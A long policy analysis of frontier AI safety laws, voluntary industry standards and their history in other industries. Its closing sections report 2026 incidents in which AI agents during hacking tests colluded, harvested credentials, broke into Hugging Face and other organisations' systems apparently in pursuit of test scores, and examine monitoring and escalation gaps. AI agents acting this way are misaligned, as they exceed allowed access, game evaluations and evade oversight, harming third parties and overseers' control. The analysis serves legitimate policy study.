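The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from such models. Independent experts then wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, each signatory commits to a framework with risk tiers, much like those in company policies. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable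 under criteria it set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| Element | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Promised | Kept; compulsory for large developers | Kept; must go into detail | Kept, but the public may see only a summary |
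| Thresholds | Company says which risks are intolerable, with examples | Weakened: company describes whatever thresholds it uses | Weakened, as in California | Kept, as criteria for acceptable risk |
| Not going ahead if risks stay too high | Promised | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, using the company's own criteria |
| Outside assessment | Company explains whether and how outsiders take part | Kept | Kept | Strengthened: required, with exceptions |
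| Reporting incidents to government | General promise to work towards sharing information | Added: within 15 days | Added: within 72 hours | Added: within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by a general promise to assess risks at every stage | Added: confidential summaries, normally every three months | Added, as in California | Kept: assessment throughout a model's life |
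| Maximum fine | None | Added: $1 million per violation | Added: $1 million, then $3 million | Added, under the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws therefore leave out the most demanding promise made in Seoul. They partly make up for this by requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework commits it to stop training in certain circumstances, the company breaks the law by carrying on. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Karnofsky's reasons for the change were unrelated to SB 53, but a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises makes ambitious promises riskier.

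The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Bad publicity would probably hurt them more. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban may be more useful than the small fines suggest, because employees and outside evaluators will sometimes know that a statement is false.

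SB 53 includes versions of only two of the seven measures described earlier. Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal models and give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation. The protection covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. The law also requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not to limit outbound traffic. It does not mention filtering training data, keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning, reviewing logs or publishing a specification.

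Some of these measures could enter the law later without a new statute, because each company's framework must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If reviewing logs became such a practice, every large developer would have to address it. A company could probably comply by explaining that it reviews very few logs, but it would have to say so publicly.

### Audits in Illinois

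Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, which cites NBC News.

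Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, follows SB 53 closely. The new part sets out how the audit works:

- The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and its fee can't depend on the result.
- The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
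- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. The audit should catch a company that claims to review its logs but doesn't. However, the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which may hope to be hired again.

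No frontier developer was known to commission a yearly audit of this kind, so Illinois had no established baseline to copy, but it did have related laws and practices to draw on. California and New York had already settled the definitions and most of the duties, which left legislators one major addition to debate. The companies were also familiar with outside assessment. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the Seoul signatories had agreed to consider outsiders' evaluations where appropriate. Auditing is also much older than AI, and Cooley compares the new duty with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

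Legislators also gave companies time. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that enough AI auditors could establish themselves. Illinois allowed about 18 months. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could be an auditor and protected confidential information. The changes addressed concerns from Republican senators, the state's emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Anthropic.

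Support from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Daily Herald reported, probably helped the Illinois bill too. In California, legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 while trying to satisfy opponents. Business groups still opposed SB 53 or demanded changes when the committee wrote its analysis, although some may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the difference between the two states, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened after Pritzker had signed the Illinois law.

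Only some versions of the Illinois proposal included the audit. The official summary of a bill with the same title, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, did not mention audits. A separate bill from Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, listed audits. SB 315 added audits to text that companies already knew from California.

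Illinois also tried to protect its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. California lets companies satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Under the Illinois bill, a federal rule can replace the state's requirements only if it also requires equivalent audits. Congress could still override all the state laws.

A duty in one state may be enough to create a national practice, since a developer that has to pay for an audit in Illinois can show the same report elsewhere. If that happens, the law will have created the baseline instead of copying an existing practice. Lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

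### What companies asked for in 2026

In 2026, industry supported two more California bills about outside assessment. AB 1405, as first drafted, would make AI auditors register with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. This could help with a weakness of the Illinois law, which relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. That would have given a private standard more weight in court than Hand gave to industry custom, so the bill's value would have depended heavily on how demanding the certifiers were.

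Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. National rules would bind competitors in every state and spare companies from following several different laws, but they could also be weaker than the state laws they replaced. OpenAI's record is a reason to wait for its position on a specific bill before judging its support. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 the following year, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It then supported SB 315, a state law that requires audits but doesn't ban dangerous releases.

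The White House Accord of September relies instead on voluntary action, covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. If the companies keep to the Accord and hire outside auditors as planned, they will have about a year's experience with them before the Illinois duty begins. They would then find it harder to argue that the duty is impractical. A court might also treat their audits as evidence of what a careful developer does.

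### Whether the laws needed the practice

There is strong evidence that legislators borrowed from existing practice. California and New York cited the companies' frameworks in their findings, and whole passages of the three state laws match. The link between the Seoul commitments and SB 53 is looser. Both mention thresholds, outside assessment and the security of "unreleased model weights", but the wording differs, and legislators also drew on the report Newsom commissioned.

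It is much harder to show that the laws would have failed otherwise. The best evidence is that governors in California and New York rejected bans on dangerous releases but accepted a duty to publish frameworks, which companies were already doing. Both legislatures had passed the tougher version, so existing practice may matter more for getting a governor's signature than for winning votes. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

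Other differences could explain the same results. SB 53 had much smaller fines than SB 1047, and an expert report behind it. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and lacked a basis in evidence. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, so the first objection doesn't explain why he signed it. He may have cared more that its duties were lighter, whether or not companies were already carrying them out. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes New York's changes to pressure from the technology industry. The industry would presumably have resisted an expensive duty even if a few companies had already accepted it.

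Two laws also show that a measure can become law before it is common practice. Illinois required annual audits before developers had made them routine. European legislators agreed on the AI Act's main duties in December 2023, when very few companies had a safety framework. Companies' frameworks became useful later, when experts worked out the details. Both cases suggest that a measure's cost, and whether it could stop a launch, affect its chances of becoming law at least as much as how many companies already use it. The EU Code restricts launches, and several leading developers signed it, but it lets each company decide which risks are acceptable.

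## Whether voluntary standards help or delay law: evidence from other industries

American laws on frontier AI mostly require what the largest companies were already doing, and they are too recent to show whether legislators will later demand more. In the egg, chemical and refrigerant industries, laws also followed voluntary measures years ago, with mixed results.

### Ceiling or floor

The objection to a voluntary baseline is that it may prevent a better law. When companies adopt a modest set of measures, voters and legislators see the industry doing something and lose interest in regulating it, or legislators pass a law that only repeats existing practice. If the companies had done nothing, the public would have demanded a stricter law and got it. The baseline then becomes the most the law requires, whereas Karnofsky hopes legislators will treat it as a minimum and build on it.

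Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, argue that public support for a law may move either way when companies change their behaviour. It may fall because people think the problem is being dealt with, or rise because they realise that there is a problem that needs a law.

A voluntary standard that precedes a law didn't necessarily help bring it about, because public alarm can produce both. The absence of a law doesn't show that a standard delayed it, either. Campaigners often turn to companies because they think legislation is slow and easily blocked, so voluntary standards tend to appear where a law was unlikely anyway. Researchers can get better evidence by experiment if they tell some randomly chosen people about a voluntary measure, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether they want a law. Where only a historical record exists, it helps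 to compare what the law required with what companies were already doing.

A baseline can also make a weak law more likely and a strict one less likely. Suppose a strict law would remove 40% of some risk, and a weak law that copies the baseline would remove 15%. If the baseline guarantees the weak law but rules out the strict one, it is harmful only if the strict law would otherwise have more than a 37.5% chance of passing (15 ÷ 40).

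### Cage-free eggs

Karnofsky's main analogy comes from his time at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he co-founded. He told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and that once a few companies had agreed, others followed quickly. He considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme at changing the world.

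The main American pledges and laws came in this order:

| Year | Pledges | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | California voters approve Proposition 2, which from 2015 gives hens room to turn around and spread their wings |
| 2010 | | California extends the rule to eggs brought in from other states |
| 2015 | McDonald's promises to use only cage-free eggs in the US and Canada by 2025 | |
| 2016 | Walmart and most other large grocers make similar promises | Massachusetts voters approve limits on confinement |
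| 2018 | | California voters approve Proposition 12, which requires cage-free housing from 2022 |
| 2019 | | Washington, Oregon and Michigan pass cage-free laws |
| 2020–2021 | | Colorado, Utah and Nevada pass similar laws |

A law therefore preceded the big wave of pledges, and stricter laws followed it. By 2023, ten states were trying to phase out sales of conventional eggs by 2026, some through ballots and others through their legislatures, according to Choices' *Do consumers really know what cage-free is and what it entails?*

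The pledges did not stop these laws, and in some states they may have helped. Michigan's egg industry backed the state's 2019 law. A farmer who has already paid for cage-free barns to supply McDonald's has good reason to want competitors to do the same. But pledges probably mattered less in California and Massachusetts, where the public voted directly and campaigners did not have to persuade a legislature that the measure was practical. The same animal welfare groups campaigned for both the pledges and the laws, so the laws might have passed without the pledges.

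Companies have kept many of their cage-free promises, but far from all. Karnofsky put adherence at "like 50%, maybe more", and said that campaigners returned to protest when companies fell short. McDonald's reached its US goal early, while several large supermarket chains missed or postponed theirs. The share of American hens kept cage-free rose from well under 10% before 2015 to roughly 40% by 2024.

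Both pledges and laws caused that increase, and their effects are hard to separate. Mendez and Peacock (2023) wrote that the effect of the pledges was not well known, although pledges account for a large part of all spending on farmed animal advocacy. By their count, hundreds of companies worldwide had made such pledges over the previous decade. Their study used data from 44 countries over 13 years and controlled for legislation, which is necessary to isolate the effect of the pledges.

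The campaign also offers some support for the objection. The new state laws generally require only cage-free housing, as the pledges do, so farmers can still keep hens indoors in crowded barns. There is still no federal law on hen housing. In 2011, the Humane Society of the United States and the main egg producers' association agreed to ask Congress for one that would have required larger cages, but Congress didn't pass it. A stronger national law was already unlikely before most of the pledges existed, so it is difficult to blame the pledges for its absence, but they don't seem to have made it more likely.

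Karnofsky doubts the analogy is perfect. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are bigger and probably more prepared to ignore protests than some food companies were. He also expects more of the work to be deciding what to ask for and making it practical. He hopes that mild pressure will be enough because AI companies compete for talent. The egg campaign provides little evidence on this point, since few people consider a supermarket's egg policy when deciding whether to work there.

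### Experiments on support for regulation

Two groups of researchers have tested directly whether voluntary action changes people's minds about law, and they reached different conclusions.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies restrict themselves voluntarily. They covered six issues, including whether to ban all plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

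This is the best evidence for the ceiling, and it is awkward for a strategy of spreading cheap measures across the industry. Activists and officials reacted the same way as voters, which matters because one might expect people who follow an issue closely to be harder to satisfy.

Dana and Nadler ran two studies and found that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political views. They suggested that legislators could mention companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

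Much of the disagreement may be because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring the practice that companies had just adopted. Someone could consistently think that a practice should be compulsory if every company can follow it, and that a ban is unnecessary if companies are already doing something. If this explanation is right, a voluntary measure increases support for a law that requires the same measure and reduces support for a stricter one. The studies also used different issues and participants, so this explanation needs its own test. An experiment could describe one voluntary measure to everyone, then ask some people about a law requiring that measure and others about a stricter law.

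The pattern fits the egg laws, which stopped at cage-free housing. It also resembles the outcome in California and New York, which rejected bans on dangerous AI releases but required safety frameworks, though the bans would also have cost companies much more.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted shortly after reading about a company's actions. A legislator also hears from lobbyists, donors and the other party, and may not vote on a bill until years later. By then, an accident may have changed opinions. The results show that voluntary programmes can reduce the demand for stricter law, but they don't measure how many laws have failed as a result.

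### Why companies volunteer

If modest measures can prevent a strict law, a company has a financial reason to adopt them even if it doesn't care about the problem. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this choice in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to restrict themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If it does, companies and the public both lobby, and the government sets the rules.

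Suppose a law would be worth $100 million a year to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $30 million. Companies would spend $10 million opposing the law and $60 million obeying it. If they instead adopt voluntary measures that cost them $35 million and are worth $70 million to the public, the law would add only $30 million of benefit. That is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public gains $70 million, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. The companies save $35 million compared with opposing the law and then obeying it.

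Nobody is worse off in this example, and if the companies offer slightly more than they need to, everybody gains. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which this holds generally. So critics need to show more than that a voluntary measure prevented a law, because society may have got much of the law's benefit without an expensive political fight.

Companies offer more when they take the threat of a law more seriously. If the campaign would cost the public $80 million, companies need to offer only $20 million worth of measures, and if it would cost more than $100 million, they don't need to offer any. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found evidence of this in American data on toxic emissions. Companies cut their emissions more where conservation groups had more members. Campaigning for a law can therefore improve voluntary measures even if the law never passes, and a group that promises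 not to seek legislation gives up much of its influence.

The good result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If people believe the measures are worth $70 million and they are really worth $20 million, the public has lost $50 million by not campaigning for a law. The result also depends on who can campaign. People who live abroad or aren't yet born could be harmed by a catastrophe caused by AI, but they can't campaign, so companies don't have to offer them anything.

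Companies also have a reason not to volunteer. Dana and Nadler note that regulators may demand more from a company that has shown it can do more. If they do, the voluntary measure becomes a minimum, but a company that expects this may do less or keep quiet about what it does.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds time and boycotts to the theory. In its model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. When no regulator is active, a company restricts itself to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for activists. When a regulator is active, the company restricts itself to prevent regulation, and activists use boycotts to make regulation more likely. The delay is tolerable if the harm builds up slowly and people can repair it, but much more serious if the worst harm could come during it.

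### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public's opinion of chemical companies, already poor, got worse, and the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

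King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied what the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme achieved. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

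Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive, with no outside check required. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

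King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of the toxic chemicals that American factories emit. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, and counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than they predicted from its size and type of product.

King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

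Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The statistical models also explained little of the variation in improvement, because emissions often stay level for years and then drop when a factory installs new equipment. The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it.

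Responsible Care shows how a baseline can fail, whether or not it delays law. A company that joins looks the same as other members, whatever it does in its factories. Membership can even help a company defend itself against a negligence claim, because the company can cite the industry's custom.

The evidence on delay is mixed. In 1990, a year after the chemical industry's voluntary programme began, Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act, with new rules on toxic emissions and chemical accidents. After the attacks of September 2001, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on security at chemical plants, but the full Senate never voted on it. The industry had introduced its own security programme by then. Congress did not authorise federal security standards until 2006, in a law that let the government accept private security programmes as an alternative. The industry's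 security programme may have contributed to the delay, but companies also strongly opposed a part of the Senate bill that could have made them change their chemicals and processes.

Responsible Care became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the research that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the new security programme was mandatory, with outside verification. Basta, writing for the trade magazine Chemical Processing, accepted that the programme may have begun as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but thought its later development remarkable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme improve.

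That research was possible only because a 1986 law required companies to report their emissions. Without those reports, the chemical industry could have kept claiming that Responsible Care was succeeding, and nobody could have shown otherwise.

King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants and has twice shown its assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The scholar Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox drew on, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. There were also few nuclear companies, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. Voluntary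 standards worked well in this case because a powerful regulator already existed.

### CFCs

CFCs were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Many shoppers stopped buying sprays that contained them. In 1975, S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Switching was fairly easy because other propellants were available and often cheaper. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978, after many companies had switched.

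This part is close to what Karnofsky hopes for. But CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency considered limiting those uses too, but it didn't follow through. The ban on sprays may have made the problem seem less urgent. Ronald Reagan's election that November is at least as good an explanation, since it brought in a government hostile to new regulation.

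DuPont, the largest CFC producer, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. In 1986, it said it could have them ready in about five years if demand justified the investment. Customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap.

Governments changed that in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In March 1988, after the treaty and new evidence of damage to the ozone layer, DuPont promised to phase out production. In 1990, governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

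For sprays, the cheap measure came before the law, but for most other uses the law came first and helped make the measure cheap. Refrigerator makers would probably have taken much longer to adopt substitutes voluntarily, because producers of substitutes had to spend heavily before they had any certain customers. The treaty then became stricter as substitutes appeared and the evidence of harm improved. It is the clearest example here of a binding rule that worked as a floor, although that rule was a law and not a voluntary standard.

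### What made the difference

In these cases, voluntary measures helped most with laws that required what companies were already doing. They became a baseline for law on sprays and cage-free eggs, where the alternative was affordable, people could check whether companies had adopted it, and some of those companies had reason to want their competitors held to the same rule. Voluntary measures did little by themselves to produce stricter rules, which for CFCs required alarming new evidence and a treaty that governments could revise. Voluntary programmes were weakest when members set their own targets and nobody checked the results.

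Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. The AI industry has some advantage here, because a handful of frontier developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can. They also share a reputation, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. But they compete far more fiercely than nuclear companies did, and no AI regulator has powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

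AI companies' safety measures are also harder to check than those in the other industries. An inspector can see whether hens are in cages, and King and Lenox could use a public database of emissions. No comparable information exists for filtering training data or reviewing logs. Until it does, the public may give companies credit for measures they have barely carried out. In the economic model, this is when everyone except the companies can lose. For this reason, the new duties to report incidents and undergo audits may help later regulation more than their modest requirements suggest.

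The White House Accord makes modest promises, and the largest American developers have all signed it. This is close to the arrangement that reduced support for regulation most in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Supporters of a stricter law could reduce the risk of losing public support by saying from the start which further measures they want and by when. None of the experiments discussed here tested whether that helps, but it would at least make it harder for people to mistake the Accord for a complete solution.

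The most important difference with AI may be how much time governments have to act. Ten years passed between California's first hen-housing vote and its cage-free vote, and 13 between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Hens suffered and the ozone layer thinned in the meantime, but governments could still act and the ozone layer could slowly recover. If AI systems become capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years, a delay that long could mean a strict law comes too late to help. But a short deadline leaves less time to pass a strict law from scratch, which makes measures that companies can adopt at once more valuable.

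## How much risk cheap measures can remove

Even if cheap measures spread to most developers and become law, they may leave most of the danger in place. Karnofsky, who argued about this with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, thinks a company makes the world at least a little safer if it gives its models less reason to scheme and monitors them more closely. He said some people think a partial victory in AI safety is worth nothing, but he had never understood why any argument for that view should get even a 50% chance of being right.

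Wiblin worried that the worst frontier developer would decide the outcome whatever the others did. A reckless company might have the best model because it spends the least on safety, and other companies' systems might be too weak to stop that model if it went rogue. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try one model after another until one complies. In either case, making a careful company more careful would make little difference.

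### Whether the side with more resources wins

Karnofsky agreed that this would be largely true if Anthropic kept its measures to itself, so his answer depends on other companies copying them. He imagined the three most successful companies taking some level of precautions, possibly far below what he would want, a second group taking fewer, and some irresponsible developers taking none. The leading companies' AI systems would run most of the economy and help detect and stop dangerous systems elsewhere. He compared this to policing, where criminals ignore rules that bind the police, but the police have more resources and crime rarely destroys a civilisation. He thought the chance of a good outcome in such a world should be "more than 50/50".

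Wiblin thought biological weapons were the strongest case against Karnofsky's view, because attacking may be easier than defending. An engineered pandemic also can't be undone, whereas the police can usually learn from one crime before the next. Wiblin also feared that one company might pull far ahead, particularly if AI systems start speeding up AI research, and that countries might hand military power to AI before they are comfortable with it. A country in a hurry might buy from a careless company. Karnofsky accepted that recklessness can sometimes be an advantage. He hopes the careless companies will be behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem".

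Falling behind may make a company more careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponents' last moves. Company boards may behave differently from people in an experiment, but the result is a reason to doubt that the last few developers will adopt a measure just because the leaders have.

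### One measure, different dangers

A hypothetical example shows when the last few developers without a safeguard matter. The safeguard stops 80% of harmful uses on any model that has it, and companies with 90% of the market adopt it.

Some harms are roughly proportional to use, such as an assistant deleting customers' files by mistake. Of every 100 such accidents that would happen without the safeguard, 90 would involve models that now have it, and it prevents 72 of those. Companies that haven't adopted it account for only the other 10.

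Suppose 100 people want help making a biological weapon. If they all know which model lacks the safeguard, and it is as capable as the others, they will use that one and the safeguard will stop nobody. If they start with the model they normally use, the safeguard blocks 72 of them at first, and how many it stops in the end depends on how many of those 72 then try another model.

| What happens | Harm prevented at 90% adoption | Harm prevented if everyone adopts |
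|---|---|---|
| Harm is proportional to use | 72% | 80% |
| Half of the blocked users switch to the unprotected model | 36% | 80% |
| Every malicious user chooses the unprotected model | 0% | 80% |

Persuading the last company prevents only another 8% of the harm in the first case, but in the third all the benefit depends on persuading it. The argument for a law that covers every developer is therefore much stronger for weapons than for everyday accidents.

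The third case assumes that the unprotected model is as capable as the best protected one. If an attacker instead has a 3% chance of success with the protected model but only 1% with the unprotected one, moving all 100 attackers to the unprotected model reduces the expected number of successful attacks from three to one. This benefit lasts only until the unprotected model catches up. Governments can use that time to improve their defences against disease, but if they don't, the delay has no lasting benefit. A law also can't easily restrict a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

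A misaligned AI system is different, because no attacker chooses where it will appear. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of creating a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If four of the companies halve their risk, the total falls to 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.9), or 27%. This removes about a third of the risk, even though a single failure anywhere would be catastrophic. But if the fifth company starts with a 40% chance and the others with 2% each, halving the risk at those four lowers the total only from 45% to 42%.

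Wiblin's objection is therefore strongest if one developer is much more dangerous than the rest. If several leading companies are about equally dangerous, which is possible, most of them can reduce the risk considerably even if the last one doesn't take part. These calculations also leave out the help that careful companies' systems might give in stopping a rogue system, which is central to Karnofsky's case.

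*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers that divide their effort between safety and performance. It found that the way risks combine can change which developer it is best to help. In this model, subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. Karnofsky's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier may therefore depend on how much more careful the company is than its rivals.

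### Whether there is a threshold

Some pessimists dismiss partial success for a different reason. As Wiblin described their view, getting an AI system to do roughly what people want may require 100 different things, and people are doing perhaps half of them. Spreading a few more good ideas would then achieve almost nothing. Karnofsky calls this pattern a "logistic success curve", because the chance of success stays near zero until safety work passes a critical point and then rises steeply. He associates the view with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI.

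Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He thinks it assumes that an AI system will ruthlessly pursue a single goal, so that anything short of perfect alignment is fatal. He distinguishes between a misaligned system, which does things its developers didn't want, and one that also tries to gain power over people. Humans have plenty of bad impulses too, but most people still do useful work and don't try to take over the world.

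In July 2025, Karnofsky said that researchers had looked for ambitious, resource-seeking AI systems and found few signs of them, though he expected that new training methods might well produce them. A year later, the behavior of OpenAI's agents provided evidence for both sides. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of them collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), others refused to take part, and a few even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The agents were pursuing a better test score rather than control of the world, which fits Karnofsky's distinction, but they did serious damage in the process.

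### What the incidents of 2026 show

The incidents also help in judging cheap precautions, because the companies have described which ones were missing. OpenAI was running a difficult test of its models' hacking abilities and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

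Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its models, also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. They then gained access to three organisations' systems. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

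The table lists the simpler precautions. The last column is a judgement based on the companies' accounts.

| Precaution | Before the incident | Afterwards | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests | Required for tests and reinforcement learning with tools on its strongest models | Probably, if staff had acted on the alert |
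| OpenAI: the instructions and automatic reviews it uses for customers | Not used in these tests | OpenAI measured what they would have done | Probably far fewer attacks, but perhaps not none |
| OpenAI: rules on who must hear about a warning and who can stop a test | Warnings in May and June did not stop the tests | Clearer rules and tools for stopping tests quickly | Possibly, since the warnings came weeks earlier |
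| OpenAI: rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible | Agents rarely gave up | More training of this kind | Unknown, but it addresses a main cause |
| Anthropic: prompt review of test records | Earliest incident unnoticed for about three months | Real-time monitoring | It could have prevented later incidents, but not the first |
| Anthropic: checks on outside testers' environments | Misconfiguration missed | New rules for outside testers | Probably for the three break-ins, but not for the UK incident |

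OpenAI already had the most important of these measures, monitoring, but had not extended it to these tests. OpenAI had to turn off the safeguards that block hacking to measure the models' abilities, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have interfered. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

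That claim deserves some caution. OpenAI was describing the system it had in late August, after its investigators had used hindsight to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their investigation and they had not seen its report before publication.

An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's technical report says that on 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using a shared system to communicate during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May, but the managers responsible for the response in early July did not understand how serious it was. Clear rules on whom to tell and when to stop would have cost much less than more monitoring, and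 without them more monitoring might have achieved little.

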